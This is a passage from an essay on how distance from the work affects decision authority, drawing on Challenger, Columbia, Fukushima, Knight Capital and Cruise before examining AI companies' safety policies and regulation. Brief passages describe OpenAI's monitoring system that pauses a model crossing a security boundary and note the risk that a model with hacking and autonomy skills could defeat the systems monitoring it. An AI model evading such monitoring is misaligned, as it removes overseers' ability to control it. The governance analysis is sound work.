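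British regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. The following year the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' soundness, fined Abarca personally £81,620. Abarca had been chief executive of Sabis's Spanish company before joining TSB, so he was unusually well placed to question Sabis's promises. The law firm Freshfields interprets the decision to mean that he should have investigated further and challenged Sabis, especially after the problems during preparation. The regulator also considered that when a manager has technical expertise the rest of the board lacks, it is all the more important for that manager to recognise whether a decision is really theirs to take. The same could apply to the one executive at an AI company who understands the safety tests.

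TSB's board publicly disagreed with parts of the investigation, which its chairman said "doesn't paint the full picture".

### Would someone closer have decided better?

In all three cases the approver lacked something that somebody else knew, but the remedy would have been different each time. Aldrich and Moore were missing one fact on the night of 27 January, and a telephone call would have supplied it. Thiokol's managers already had the information. They listened to the engineers for hours and discounted what they heard, so a better channel would not have helped them, but a rule that doubt means no launch might have. At TSB, and to some extent at the FAA, the people approving did not ask for evidence they were entitled to see. A board in that position could learn a lot by asking a few blunt questions and demanding to see the actual test results.

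Critics of distant authority also have to show that someone closer would have chosen better, and the cases give much weaker support for that. The *Challenger* engineers would have made the right decision on the night before the launch, but they had signed off on the same seals for years. On the 737 MAX, authority had already moved closer to the work, because Boeing's employees were doing the FAA's checking. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure put "faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers" first in its list of causes. At TSB, the organisation that knew the platform best recommended testing only half of it. The 737 MAX and TSB cases are better evidence for independent scrutiny than for leaving decisions to the builders.

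### The approvals that nobody investigates

Investigators and witnesses both know the outcome, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The launch director told the Rogers Commission that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53-degree limit. He may well have been right, but hardly anyone in his position would have said otherwise. Some inquiries are also commissioned or conducted by bodies involved in the events. TSB commissioned the investigation of TSB, and the House Committee on Science and Technology admitted that it had helped create the pressure on NASA to launch more often.

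A more basic difficulty is that inquiries start from failures. Suppose an organisation makes 1,000 approvals and 20 end badly. Staff had objected beforehand in 18 of the 20, so investigators find an ignored warning nearly every time. Whether the approvers were foolish depends on the other 980. If staff also objected to 30% of those, there were 294 false alarms, and only about 6% of the approvals they objected to ended badly. If they objected to 1%, there were about 10 false alarms, and the figure is about 65%. Reports on the 20 failures can't show which of these was the case.

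There is a partial answer for *Challenger*. Mulloy testified that project managers worked through many problems that they never reported to Aldrich, so an ordinary technical worry was probably a weak signal. But Vaughan notes that engineers had never before recommended against launching on the eve of a launch. An objection that rare deserved a telephone call, and this judgement does not rely on hindsight. There is no similar count for Boeing or TSB.

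Approvals that turn out well can contain the same mistakes. On 30 March 1984, NASA headquarters approved a shuttle flight while accepting that hot gas might erode the O-rings, using much the same reasoning as in later reviews. The crew came home safely, and no commission examined the decision. But a few days later NASA's deputy administrator, who was about as far from the boosters as anyone in the agency, ordered a formal review of the seals. Marshall and Thiokol took until August 1985 to complete their answer.

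## Inquiries into decisions made during emergencies

In an emergency, the danger continues while people decide, so waiting is also a decision. The *Challenger* launch was different because NASA could have postponed it while someone looked at the seals again. Inquiries have reconstructed four emergencies in detail. Managers had days to act on the damaged space shuttle *Columbia* (2003), hours at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant (2011) and 45 minutes at the trading firm Knight Capital (2012). At the robotaxi company Cruise (2023), the accident was soon over, but officials had to decide whether the rest of the fleet should keep driving. All four cases ended badly, so these inquiries have the same limits as others that start from a failure.

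### The photographs of *Columbia*'s wing

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after lift-off, a large piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle spent 16 days in orbit before breaking up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers on the ground had wanted the US military to photograph the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) documents their requests day by day.

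| Date | Moment of decision |
|---|---|
| 17 January | Photo analysts find the strike on film. Their chairman, Bob Page, asks the shuttle manager Wayne Hale for military pictures. |
| 21 January | Engineers assessing the damage agree that they need pictures, and Rodney Rocha, who co-chairs their team, e-mails his own managers. A contractor's manager separately asks Lambert Austin, another shuttle manager, how to get them. |
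| 22 January | Hale and Austin have contacted the military. Linda Ham, who chairs the mission management team, asks who needs the pictures. NASA cancels Hale's request within 90 minutes of making it. |
| 23 January | A mission control representative offers to pursue the matter. Rocha declines, expecting the managers to refuse again. |
| 24 January | Ham's team hears that the engineers have found no threat to the flight. |
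| 29 January | A senior headquarters official accepts an offer of military pictures, but only at low priority. Nobody takes any. |

Ham telephoned several managers to find out whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and they all said no. She did not ask the engineers analysing the strike. They had sent their request through their own engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, so managers took it for a technical wish rather than an urgent need. The Board found that managers asked who wanted the pictures instead of whether the pictures would help. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good military pictures were, and nobody tried to find out.

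When the engineers heard about the cancellation, they took it as a final answer to their own request. A manager had told their other co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". They had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, as engineers had on the night before the *Challenger* launch, but they could not prove that the damage was serious without seeing it. Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", printed it and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads.

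Engineers filled the briefing room at 7 a.m. on 24 January, and some had to stand in the hallway. They showed slides and stressed how uncertain their analysis was. An hour later Don McCormack, the manager they had briefed, gave Ham's team a spoken summary without the slides. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but the conversation turned to whether NASA would have to replace some tiles after landing. Nobody asked to see the analysis, and the official minutes left out the foam.

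The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described how information is "rolled-up", or shortened and simplified, as it rises through a hierarchy. It also criticised NASA for using slides in place of technical papers. It said a senior manager might have read one slide, which had six levels of headings and bullet points, without realising that lives were at risk. A clearer slide might have helped McCormack, but it would not have helped the people who heard only his summary.

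The engineers had also misjudged the damage. They used a program called Crater, which earlier engineers had tested on debris of up to three cubic inches, while the foam measured about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted this because the program usually overestimated damage. The analyst who ran it had used it only twice before and did not consult more experienced colleagues in California. A similar calculation suggested that debris could break the panels on the wing's front edge if it struck at more than 15 degrees, and one scenario had it striking at 21. The engineers reasoned that the foam would not get through because it was lighter than the ice used in the original tests, but it had broken one of those panels.

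On 27 January, Rocha and several colleagues told a manager they agreed there was no threat to the flight, although most of the engineers still wanted photographs. Letting the engineers make the final judgement would therefore probably not have saved the crew, but letting them order the photographs might have, because they knew what information they lacked.

At the Board's request, NASA later examined whether a rescue had been possible. By working around the clock, it could have had the shuttle *Atlantis* ready by 10 February, and *Columbia*'s crew could have kept their air breathable until 15 February. The Board considered the plan challenging but feasible, provided that managers had established how bad the damage was before 22 January. The rescue would also have exposed a second crew to the same risk from falling foam. On this timetable, Page's request of 17 January was the most important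 one, and Hale did not act on it until the 22nd. Ham's team met only five times during the flight, although it was required to meet daily.

### Seawater at Fukushima Daiichi

A magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's Pacific coast at 2.46 p.m. on 11 March 2011. *Issues for the Second Independent Accident Investigation* (Suzuki, 2026) describes how the earthquake cut the Fukushima plant's outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded its switchboards and emergency generators. Staff of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had to cool the reactors with fire engines and power the instruments with car batteries. The site manager, Masao Yoshida, answered to TEPCO's headquarters in Tokyo, and the prime minister's office was pressing both him and headquarters for news.

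The best-known dispute between them took place the next day:

- **About 7.10 a.m.** Prime Minister Naoto Kan arrives by helicopter and presses Yoshida to release steam from reactor 1 before the pressure bursts its containment.
- **3.36 p.m.** A hydrogen explosion wrecks the building around reactor 1.
- **7.04 p.m.** Yoshida's staff, short of fresh water, start pumping seawater into the reactor.
- **About 7.25 p.m.** Ichiro Takekuro, a senior TEPCO figure at the prime minister's office, telephones Yoshida and tells him to stop because Kan has not yet agreed. Headquarters goes along with this.
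- **Minutes later.** Yoshida quietly tells a colleague to ignore what he is about to say, then orders a halt over the video link to Tokyo. The pumping continues.
- **7.55 p.m.** Kan approves the use of seawater.

Kan had not ordered a stop. He had asked whether seawater might restart the nuclear chain reaction, and his advisers did not rule it out. Takekuro, a company executive who, like Kan, was not at the plant, guessed that Kan wanted the company to wait for permission and gave the order to stop.

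Yoshida was right to keep cooling an overheating reactor, but his disobedience may have achieved less than people often assume. TEPCO later found that much of the water from the fire engines had run off into other pipes. He also deceived headquarters about the state of the reactor. That did little harm, but people in Tokyo could have made other plans believing the pumps were off.

Two official inquiries examined the response. The government appointed one, known as ICANPS, and Japan's parliament, the National Diet, created the other under a law that took effect in September 2011. Both criticised the prime minister's office for getting involved in running the plant. The parliamentary inquiry's report, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, concluded that Kan's visit took up the time of staff needed elsewhere and confused the chain of command.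 It also blamed TEPCO's headquarters for passing on political pressure instead of supporting the plant.

The inquiries differed more over the plant's own staff. ICANPS, the government's inquiry, faulted specific decisions. At reactor 1, staff at both the plant and headquarters assumed for hours that an emergency cooling system was working when it had largely stopped. At reactor 3, early on 13 March, operators shut down a cooling pump before they had another way to inject water, and the site's leaders did not find out for about an hour. The reactor then went more than six hours without water. The parliamentary inquiry put more of the blame on TEPCO for training and equipping its staff badly. It also could not rule out that the earthquake had damaged reactor 1 before the tsunami arrived, while ICANPS attributed the loss of cooling to the tsunami.

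If ICANPS is right about reactor 3, people close to the equipment made a serious mistake of their own, and the person above them could not correct it because he did not know about it. This is compatible with the parliamentary inquiry's finding about the training, which, if correct, means that part of the mistake goes back to decisions made at headquarters years earlier.

Some decisions did belong in Tokyo, because a plant manager cannot evacuate a town and TEPCO needed help from the army and the fire services. Kan's defenders also credit him with preventing TEPCO from abandoning the plant on 15 March, when he went to its headquarters and set up a joint command. But the National Diet of Japan inquiry found no evidence that the company had decided to withdraw everyone. In a later independent review, the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2022) said that the accident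 had exposed a "management crisis".

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Staff who worked with Knight Capital's trading system every day tried to fix it when it failed on 1 August 2012, and one of their repairs made the failure worse. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes these events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

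The trouble began with new code that Knight installed, from 27 July, on the eight servers that sent its orders to stock exchanges. A technician missed one server, and no second person checked. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

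At 8.01 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system began e-mailing a group of staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9.30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. When trading began, the eighth server sent orders continuously. Senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

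The technology team looked for the fault while the system went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and Power Peg then started running on those servers too. Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes, by which time the system had turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. The firm lost over $460 million.

Removing the latest change is a sensible first response to most software faults. It failed here because nobody knew that one server was different from the others. But Knight could have disconnected the system from the market without a diagnosis, because the size of the position was reason enough and senior staff could see it. The SEC concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, which Knight had not given them.

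Knight's executives had made their own mistakes months before. In October 2011 the firm lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend drill. Knight fixed that problem without checking whether its other systems could also send bad orders. In March 2012 its chief executive signed a certificate that was supposed to confirm that the firm's controls met the SEC's rule, relying partly on statements from eight senior employees. The firm's reviews had not considered what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. As at TSB, the signatures added little because nobody had checked the part that failed. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC had brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

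### What Cruise told the regulators

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, but according to Fortune (2024) its software misclassified the accident as a side-on collision. The taxi therefore tried to pull over, dragging her 20 feet and injuring her severely.

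Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what the company had then told officials. The firm interviewed 88 current or former staff and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. The report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator, gives this sequence:

| Time | Moment of decision |
|---|---|
| 2 October, evening | Staff go to the scene, and others join an online "war room". |
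| 3 October, 12.15 a.m. | Cruise holds its first meeting on the collision. |
| 3 October, 6.00 and 6.45 a.m. | The crisis team meets, followed by senior leaders. By that morning, leaders know about the dragging and have discussed it. |
| 3 October, later | Cruise briefs the mayor's office, the federal road safety regulator and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). |
| 24 October | The DMV suspends Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars. |

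More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the briefings, including some of the people who gave them. The presenters planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". They did not mention the dragging aloud because they assumed officials would see it and ask. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly. The federal regulator received a copy within hours. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the video without interruption and discussed the dragging with Cruise.

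The DMV said that Cruise had shown it only part of the video and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. The law firm Quinn Emanuel thought it more likely that Cruise had played, or tried to play, the whole video, but technical checks could not settle which version the DMV saw. *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (SiliconANGLE, 2024) reported the firm's finding that Cruise had not meant to deceive. That finding deserves some caution because the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. Cruise's leaders conceded that they had not explained the dragging in their first meetings with regulators.

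The report says that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first collision. The Nissan's role was relevant to blame, but the dragging mattered more to the DMV's decision. Other Cruise cars could have made the same mistake with someone underneath them, so the fault affected whether any of them should be on the road. The regulators had the authority to stop the fleet but didn't know about the dragging, which any of 100 people could have told them about in one sentence. Cruise's leaders knew about it on the first morning, and the company kept its service running until the suspension.

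Fortune (2023) reported that the suspension effectively shut down Cruise's robotaxi service in California and that its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million and offered to pay $75,000, according to Fortune (2024). The same article quoted the report's criticism of "poor leadership" and "mistakes in judgment". Dan Luu, who published a detailed summary of the report, argues that such conduct is normal in the technology industry and that Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies. If so, AI regulators should not count on a company to volunteer the most important fact, but could ask, for instance, what the system did after the first sign of trouble.

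### Which failures came from distance

| Emergency | Distant authority | Local judgement | Withheld information |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Columbia* | Managers stopped the request for pictures without asking the engineers | Engineers explained away alarming results | Rocha did not send his strongest objection |
| Fukushima | An executive in Tokyo told the plant to stop pumping seawater | Operators shut down reactor 3's cooling pump too early, according to ICANPS | Yoshida hid the fact that he was still pumping |
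| Knight Capital | Executives approved controls that ignored the order router | Staff removed working code from seven servers | No sign of any |
| Cruise | Regulators depended on the company for the facts | Company leaders kept the cars running and relied on a video | Briefers did not mention the dragging |

*Columbia* is the clearest case of harm from distant authority. The engineers knew what information they needed, but their requests got no further than the managers. The engineers would certainly have taken the pictures if the choice had been theirs. But distance was only part of the cause, because the engineers' own reassuring analysis made the managers' refusal easier to defend. Tokyo did interfere at Fukushima, but this probably did less damage than the loss of cooling at reactor 3. At Knight, the immediate failures were local. Cruise mainly failed to inform the regulators, and moving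 the decision closer to the cars would have left it with people who already knew about the dragging and kept the service going.

### How time pressure changes the case for central decisions

Suppose an engineer sees something odd and needs *T* minutes to get an answer from an executive. There is a probability *p* that the system is malfunctioning, in which case it does damage *D* every minute. Stopping it needlessly until the executive answers would cost *S*. If the engineer can stop it safely and restart it later, it is better to stop first and ask afterwards whenever

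*p* × *D* × *T* > (1 − *p*) × *S*

Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute. If reaching an executive took ten minutes, waiting for a decision during a real fault would have lost about $100 million. If a needless stop cost $1 million, the engineer should have stopped the system without waiting whenever the chance of a fault was more than about 1%, even if the executive was certain to decide correctly.

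The argument for stopping a system while distant decision-makers deliberate fails when stopping is dangerous. At Fukushima Daiichi, the seawater pumps were cooling the reactor, so the cautious choice was to leave them on while officials in Tokyo deliberated. People close to a system therefore need the right to keep it in its safest state, which may mean keeping part of it running.

*Columbia*'s managers had time to consult anyone they liked. Waiting an hour for a senior decision would have made almost no difference, and only senior people could obtain military cameras or a second shuttle. But the managers treated the problem as less urgent than it was. On 17 January a manager in the engineering support room noted that there was "no rush on this issue". Nobody had worked out the last day a rescue could begin, because managers assumed that nothing could be done about serious damage. In a slow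 emergency, the person in charge should first establish the deadline for acting.

Executives can also make some decisions before an emergency starts. Knight could have programmed its systems to stop trading when its total exposure reached a set limit. One of its trading groups already had an automatic shutdown of this kind for some strategies. Like the ceiling in Ottaviani's model, such a limit does not depend on knowing what is happening on the day. An executive could have set it months earlier, without knowing that Power Peg existed.

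## Who holds authority in AI company policies and in law

After a shuttle accident or a bank failure, investigators can work out who actually made the decision. Few AI decisions have been investigated this way, so most public evidence about who holds authority comes from AI companies' published safety policies and the laws that apply to those companies. These documents usually show who formally approves a decision, but not whose judgement that person relies on.

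### Six companies' decision rules

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists accountability among the elements that companies' policies share, but notes that each policy reflects its own approach. The policies differ greatly on who decides. The table below uses two versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and the 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. Companies revise these policies often, so some details may have changed.

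| Company | Who assesses and recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | What the decider receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff test the model; the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommends | The chief executive or someone the chief executive names | The board | The SAG's recommendation, reasons and list of risks |
| Anthropic | Staff write the risk assessment; outside reviewers examine some of them | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025); in some cases the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve (version 3.0, 2026) | Nobody named in 2025, but the board and Trust heard of major decisions before they took effect | Capability and safeguard reports (2025), risk reports (2026) |
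| Google DeepMind | Staff test for warning signs and draw up a response | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council | Nobody named | The response plan or safety case |
| Meta | Internal experts, sometimes with outside ones | A leadership team, which can also ask for more tests or protections | Nobody named | Test results and an estimate of the remaining risk |
| Microsoft | Staff assess the model before and after adding protections, then recommend | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Nobody named, though the board has general oversight | The assessments and a written case for deployment |
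| xAI | Owners for each main risk, whom the company planned to appoint | Nobody named | Nobody named | Not specified |

Every policy that names a decision-maker names an executive or a senior committee, never the evaluators. Of the six companies, only OpenAI explicitly gives a higher body the power to reverse a release decision. Any board can overrule its executives in principle, but a board that expects to do so needs to be kept informed, and most of these policies do not provide for that.

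OpenAI and Microsoft also let the decision-maker delegate. The person who approves a release could be much closer to the model than a chief executive, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

### What OpenAI's advisers can and cannot do

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, staff send the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) one document on a model's dangerous capabilities and another on its safeguards, including how well they work, what risk remains and any notable limits to the information. The SAG can ask for more intensive testing or get an outside expert's opinion. It is therefore entitled to far more of the evidence than the executives normally see. They receive its recommendation and the reasons for it.

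The SAG's independence is more limited than its access. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair to one-year terms and can reappoint members. The chair makes the final decision on what the group recommends. OpenAI's framework also lets leadership decide without the SAG, to make clear that the group cannot block a decision by delaying its advice. Leadership could decline to reappoint a member who objected too often. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but members must know that it could.

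The framework also asks the SAG to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. This is reasonable, since the group might otherwise ask for unnecessary tests, but it puts some of the burden of proof on the people who want to slow a release. The *Challenger* engineers lost their argument partly because the burden of proof was on them.

The SAG does have formal authority over a few matters. It approves the descriptions of how a model might cause severe harm, which determine what evaluators look for, and it settles doubtful cases about whether a model falls under the framework. It also decides whether to disclose a safety incident when staff disagree, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Because the SAG chooses what to test for, it strongly influences what the chief executive will later read.

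Any OpenAI employee may request a summary of a model's test results and of the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. An engineer who remembers an odd result can therefore check whether it reached the decision-makers. The *Columbia* engineers had no comparable right to see what their managers were passing on.

OpenAI's rules also let it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without similar protections. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. OpenAI also set the standard for its highest danger level, "Critical", and judges whether it has met that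 standard. At that level, the 2025 framework called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified the model GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, and the company began releasing it to selected business users two days later. OpenAI had spent August strengthening its safeguards, so it may well have met its own standard.

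The 2025 rules covered internal use only in part. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, issued on 18 November 2026, makes internal use a separate stage by dividing a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞, a model has to pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. The SAG may check these decisions, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI treats the move out of the research environment as a major change in risk because employees can then connect the model to the company's Slack messages and source code.

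### Who may stop a model at OpenAI

OpenAI's public incident plan did not specify who may switch off a model. OpenAI's later *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) partly addresses this for models still in training. It describes a monitoring system that sends a top-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

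This is nearly the same stop authority that a flight deck crew has, and it rightly places the burden of proof on continuing, since the teams pause unless they can show that nothing is wrong. The rule covers training and testing with tools for models at or above a certain capability, and all use of Astra with tools. It does not establish who could suspend a public service with more than a billion users, where a needless stop would do much more harm.

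### The board committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company. The committee can review decisions and demand reports from executives, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. According to OpenAI, the committee receives regular technical assessments of current and future models and reports on monitoring after release. It also meets representatives of the safety and security teams, so it does not depend entirely on what executives choose to tell it.

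Accounts differ on how much power OpenAI's safety committee has to delay a release. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, wrote that the committee can halt releases, but its chair, Zico Kolter, told O'Brien that it can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". A request is weaker than an order, although executives would presumably find it hard to refuse one from the board that controls their company.

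The committee's position also rests on agreements that OpenAI made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, when it changed its corporate structure. Kolter is not a member of the company's own board, but under the California agreement he may attend all its meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions. The arrangement is clever because an observer hears what the directors hear but has no vote to defend and no duty to the company's shareholders, though its effectiveness depends on how well informed the directors are.

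In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC, and serve as a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. He later founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center and evaluated advanced models for the US government. The Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

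Christiano is much closer to the evaluators in skill than most directors are, and should be able to tell a thorough test from a superficial one. But he left the company five years before this appointment, so his knowledge of its operations is out of date. He also needs people inside the company to tell him which tests should be examined more closely. His appointment probably improves the committee's ability to ask good questions more than its knowledge of any particular model.

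It also took expertise away from the government. Christiano remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, but will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and from everything concerning OpenAI. Few people can evaluate such models well, so when one of them joins a company's oversight committee, the public body may lose about as much as the committee gains.

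The committee's independence is also harder to judge because Bret Taylor chairs both the Foundation's board and the company's. Someone who sits on both boards can carry information between them, but may find it awkward for one to overrule the other.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

However OpenAI arranges its committees, they depend on the staff who assess its models. In December 2025, the company was advertising for a head of preparedness at $550,000 a year plus equity. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the person would work out how models might cause severe harm, run the tests, set the thresholds and determine when a model needed further restrictions. The work fed directly into release decisions.

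In *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, Constantin (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with different people responsible for biological risk and cybersecurity. According to the article, OpenAI called this streamlining ahead of a stock market listing. The next day, a spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The company said its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

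Both accounts describe a separate leader for each subject, but they differ on whether those leaders still form a team. Constantin argued that no single team now had the whole picture, while according to OpenAI, Jain has it.

Dividing the work by subject gives each risk a clear owner, which is one thing graders of safety policies look for, and lets biologists work with others who understand biology. It works less well for risks that combine. OpenAI warns in its own framework that a model with strong hacking skills that could also act alone for long periods might defeat the systems that monitor every other risk. A cybersecurity lead and an autonomy lead could each find their half of that risk acceptable even if the combination is dangerous. Whether the reorganisation did harm therefore depends on how often Jain or the SAG examines the halves together, which an organisation chart would not show.

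### Anthropic's board and its Trust

Anthropic's policy has changed more than OpenAI's. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model met the company's requirements, and told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. When the economist Ben Bernanke joined the Trust, Anthropic (2026) explained that its members are independent of the company's management and investors and own no shares in it. Under arrangements announced in 2023, the trustees also choose some of the company's directors, and in time a majority.

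In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic pledged to stop training a model that had reached a danger threshold until the company could be sure the model was safe. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that a board member had argued for flexible responses rather than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and that an executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". This fits the economic model of informal promises, which predicts that a promise will be broken when keeping it becomes too burdensome.

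Anthropic could still choose to stop, as it did with its November pause, but authority had shifted from a fixed trigger to its executives. Such a trigger, like the trading limit that Knight Capital failed to set, works even if the executives at the time are badly informed. Without one, the outcome depends on what they know and how they weigh it.

Version 3.0 of the policy replaced the pledge with reports and reviews. Anthropic now publishes periodic risk reports that give its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models. They cover the overall risk and what the company calls marginal risk, meaning how much its own models add to the danger when other companies have similar ones. According to GovAI, the board and the Trust must both approve a decision to go ahead if it rests partly on marginal risk.

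Anthropic sensibly requires extra approval from its trustees when an assessment rests on marginal risk, the argument that others are doing it anyway. People under competitive pressure will find that argument the easiest to believe, and the trustees have no shares to make it more attractive. But the people who write the assessment also decide whether it rests on marginal risk or on absolute safety, so executives partly control whether outside approval is needed. If they took an optimistic view of the overall risk, they would not need it.

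The latest version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and has rules on how to select outside reviewers, when to involve them and what access to give them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, lists further changes to governance and review, and covers a review process that comes before internal deployment. It also includes a review of the misalignment assessment, written by Anthropic's AI model, Claude. This review is a weak check on the company because Anthropic trained Claude and the assessment is about models of the same family, though Claude may well catch errors that tired staff miss.

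The trustees are about as independent as anyone with formal power over an AI company could be, but they are far from the models' operation. Bernanke led the US central bank through the 2008 financial crisis, which is good preparation for making decisions under pressure with bad information, but not for reading an evaluation log. The Trust would be a better check if it could send its own people to look at the tests, and this matters more than who fills the next vacancy.

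### What officials can see and order

In the United States and the European Union, developers can release an AI model without government approval. The table shows what powers officials do have.

| Authority | What officials can see | How soon | What they can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies, under the executive order of June 2026 | The model, if the developer offers access | Up to 30 days before a broad release | Nothing |
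| European Commission, under the AI Act | The developer's documents; the model itself or its source code if the documents are inadequate or expert advisers raise an alarm | Evaluations come after release; incident reports within 2 to 15 days | Fixes, limits on availability, withdrawal or recall, with fines for refusing |
| California, under SB 53 | Published safety policies, summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | No power to block a release; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
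| New York, under the RAISE Act | Published safety policies and incident reports | Incidents within 72 hours | No power to block a release; fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The American order gives officials the earliest access to models but the least power over them. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) notes that participation is voluntary and that the order expressly cannot be used to justify compulsory licensing or approval. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests. The government examined Astra before OpenAI released it, and Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that officials had not asked for any changes. The Next Web points out that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI did not need the officials' approval to release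 the model.

Thirty days of access could still be very useful. Officials who find a serious problem can warn the company, and executives who release the model anyway will later have to explain why they ignored the warning. But this works only if officials put their findings in writing and somebody can eventually read them.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. It can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine one that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These are the strongest powers in the table, but they depend on the company's documents, since officials normally start with those and demand access only if they fall short. OpenAI says it will consider at least every six months whether to update its report on its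 most capable models. It need not update a report if it expects to release a more capable model within a month, so officials may be reading about a model that is about to be replaced.

The states mostly learn about problems after they occur. Californian developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general enforces the law, according to the news site TensorFeed. New York's shorter reporting deadline is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The state's legislators originally voted to ban the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

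All these reporting deadlines share a weakness in that they start only when a company discovers an incident or concludes that one has occurred. A 72-hour deadline would not have shortened the two months that OpenAI took to understand the unauthorised traffic its engineers noticed in May 2026. Shorter deadlines may even give companies a reason to delay reaching a firm conclusion.

California has much more power over robotaxis than over AI models. Its Department of Motor Vehicles could suspend Cruise's permit, but SB 53 creates no permit for AI models.

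### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would have needed no licence, and the law would have overridden some state rules, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws because it was not precise enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, called the draft a variation on the Frontier Act, another federal bill, and said the draft was stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think the draft was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law.

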